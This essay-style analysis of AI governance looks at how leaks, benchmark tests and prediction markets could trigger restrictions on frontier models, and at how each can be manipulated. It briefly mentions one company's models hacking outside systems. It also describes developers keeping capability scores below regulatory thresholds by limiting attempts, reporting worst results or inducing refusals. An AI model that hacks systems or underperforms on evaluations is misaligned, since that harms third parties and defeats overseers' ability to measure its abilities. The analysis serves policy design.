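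Anthropic had already received a stronger order. A government directive forced the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Limited access to Mythos 5 resumed after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Another developer couldn't tell from that phrase what it would have to do to get a model approved.

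Investors and executives complained to Axios that officials were deciding access case by case, without rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected to the restrictions themselves and warned that the United States could lose its lead over China as a result. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model prevents less harm.

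The government had a framework for reviewing models, which supported an executive order of 2 June, but kept the framework confidential. In September, a group of advocacy organizations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Strategic leaks are more attractive when the standard for triggering a rule is secret. Under the EU's rule, someone who wants to set off an alert knows that 31 experts must agree. If nobody knows what persuades officials, a rival has little reason not to try a rumor, and the target can't show that the rumor fell short of the standard. Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they could still publish who decides, how strong the evidence must be and how long a restriction may last.

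### Amodei's proposed wait

Amodei proposed a legal alternative in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

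The wait is attractive because it would begin even if nobody suspected anything. Evaluators would examine every much stronger model, whether or not anything about it had leaked, and those inside the laboratory would see failed tests as well as successes. A leak during the wait would give evaluators something specific to check, and they could often check it before the model did any research.

Sixty to 90 days is enough for many hacking tests but far too short for another trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The delay would also be damaging if rivals elsewhere kept improving their models.

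Someone would have to define "much stronger". If it meant doubling the time horizon, a developer could release four models in a row, each with a time horizon 1.3 times as long as the last, without triggering the wait. The fourth model's time horizon would be nearly three times as long as the starting model's. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that went through the wait.

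Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping the rules that govern them to their own benefit, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, because a large developer can afford resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and Anthropic would presumably have some influence over which tests count. But the wait would most affect companies that produce much stronger models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could address much of the objection by exempting developers whose models are well behind the best and by having people whom no developer pays choose the tests.

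### Leaks as weapons

If a leak can delay a product, rivals have a reason to produce leaks. In the earlier example, a leak appeared 40% of the time when a claim was true and 5% of the time when it was false, so a leak was strong enough evidence to justify a temporary restriction.

Suppose the government announces that it will act on such leaks, and rivals respond by planting equally convincing leaks 20% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. A leak now appears 52% of the time if the claim is true and 24% if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.2, so a leak raises a 10% estimate only to 19%, which is too low to justify the restriction. Officials using reliability figures from before the announcement would not notice that leaks had become weaker evidence until they had several false alarms.

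Manipulation does less damage if a leak can trigger only a demand for test records. An honest developer can answer such a demand with little effort, so a rival gains little by provoking one. To keep leaks informative, the government should not let a leak alone delay a launch.

Developers may also leak flattering results about themselves. Basu cites reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A rumor that raised this valuation by 1% would add about $14 billion. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An anonymous boast about a model's abilities also may not count as a statement about risk.

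The timing of a leak is unreliable evidence of the leaker's motive. On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the story appeared midway through Altman's keynote at the company's developer conference. The timing was bad for OpenAI, as a rival would have wanted, but a worried employee might also have chosen it, as might an editor who knew that many readers would be following the company that day. Officials would learn more from asking OpenAI for the warnings than from studying the timing.

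### Tests that stay below the line

A developer that wants to avoid a trigger can produce a low score without falsifying anything. The startup founder Siméon Campos warned in the Axios article that companies could "game" the benchmarks that regulation relies on. One way is to limit the number of attempts at each exercise. In the earlier example, the model scores 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten. If a rule sets a threshold of 50% but doesn't fix the number of attempts, the developer can choose whether the model crosses it.

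A developer that wants to avoid a restriction can also report only its worst result. In the CUSUM example, the worst of five results would on average be low enough to hide the new ability completely.

Refusals can also hide an ability, so OpenAI counted them as correct answers in one of Astra's biology tests. This is a sensible default for any test that decides whether a trigger applies, because the developer then can't lower the score by making the model refuse more questions.

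Vague wording also gives a developer that certifies itself more leeway. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". If "several" means six, OpenAI's models could produce as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace would have brought before meeting the second condition. The framework doesn't define how to measure a generation's worth of progress, so the company would also have to judge when the six months began.

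The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause makes some sense, since holding back one model achieves less when another offers the same abilities. But OpenAI decides whether the models are comparable. A leak exaggerating a rival's abilities could therefore help a developer justify weaker safeguards without anyone tampering with a test.

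### Why a market price makes a poor trigger

If a government wrote a rule that took effect automatically when a market price reached a certain level, traders would take the rule into account. That is a problem with using a price as the trigger, though a price may look harder to manipulate than a company's own judgment.

Suppose traders in a prediction market are betting on whether attackers will use a certain model to cause $1 billion in damage this year. The government will block the model if the price of a "Yes" share reaches $0.30. Traders know that blocking it would cut the chance of the attack from 60% to 5%. No price is consistent with this rule. If the price is below $0.30, the government won't act, so a share is worth $0.60. If the price is $0.30 or higher, the government will act, so a share is worth only $0.05.

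The price might settle near $0.30 if traders were unsure whether officials would act at that level. If the danger were 60% and the chance of action 55%, a share would be worth about $0.30. A 90% danger with a 71% chance of action would give the same price. Officials then couldn't tell from the price whether the danger was serious or extreme, which is what they most need to know.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010) analyzed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, using bank supervisors as one example. Supervisors could treat a bank's low share price as a warning that it needs help. But if traders expect the help, they keep the price up, and supervisors lose the warning. Bond and colleagues found that officials learn more from a price when they already have some information of their own. In the AI example, a price of $0.05 could mean that the model is harmless, or that it is dangerous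 and traders are sure the government will block it. An official who has seen the test records can tell which is true.

The market could refund every bet if the government blocks the model. Traders would then be betting only on what happens if the government doesn't block it, so the price should return to $0.60. But if the government always blocks the model when the price reaches $0.60, someone who wanted to stop a harmless model could buy shares until the price reached that level and get all their money back. Honest traders would gain nothing by betting against them.

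It is safer to base a prediction market on a fact that the policy response won't change, such as whether outside testers will find that the model can complete a 32-step network attack. Restricting the model's release doesn't change the answer, as long as the test still goes ahead. Officials could use the market price to decide which model to test first. Thin trading and shared misreading of the evidence would still be problems, and some early price moves would come from insider trading.

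### What happened when people pushed prices

Attempts to manipulate election markets give some reassurance about those prices. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two apparent attacks on the TradeSports market for the 2004 presidential election, weeks before the exit polls leaked. On 13 September, the price of a Bush victory fell 13 points in 14 minutes. On 15 October, it fell from 54 to 10 within minutes, and TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades caused the fall. Trading volume during the attacks was about a hundred times normal.

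Other traders soon reversed both falls. Three minutes after the October attack ended, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer detect a statistically significant effect on the price. The September effect lasted about 45 minutes. They estimate that the October seller would have lost more than 10% of the investment by buying the shares back immediately.

They found the same pattern in New York, where people bet heavily on elections between 1880 and 1944 and party operatives openly joined in. In 1916 the organized market took bets worth $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Newspapers carried many accusations that parties were betting to make their candidates look stronger, but prices returned close to their earlier levels within days after the suspected bets.

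Rhode and Strumpf also tried to manipulate a market themselves. In 2000 they placed randomly timed bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, amounting to about 2% of all trading. Iowa ran two markets linked to the same vote shares, so Rhode and Strumpf could manipulate one and use the other for comparison. Prices moved sharply at first but typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours.

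A few hours is still too long for an automatic trigger. A rule based only on the latest price would have fired during the October attack, before anyone could correct the price. A weekly average would have been much harder to manipulate, because an hour at 44 points above the normal price raises it by only about a quarter of a point. To lift the average from 10% to the 29% that justified a temporary restriction in the earlier example, a manipulator would have to hold the price 44 points too high for three days.

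That might be easier in an AI market than in an election market. Traders in 2004 could see from polls that a sudden fall was unjustified, and the main TradeSports market attracted more than $15 million. Few people outside a developer know enough about an unreleased model to bet confidently against a sudden jump, and they may reasonably fear that the buyer is an insider. None of the TradeSports attacks that Rhode and Strumpf analyzed coincided with real news about the candidates. A manipulator who bought shares and planted a leak on the same morning would give other traders a reason not to bet against the new price.

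Manipulators may also have goals other than moving the price, such as publicity. The October seller invested about $20,000 and got coverage in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf therefore hesitate to call the attack a failure. If a price could block a product launch, a rival would have much more to gain than publicity and could afford to lose far more than the October seller did.
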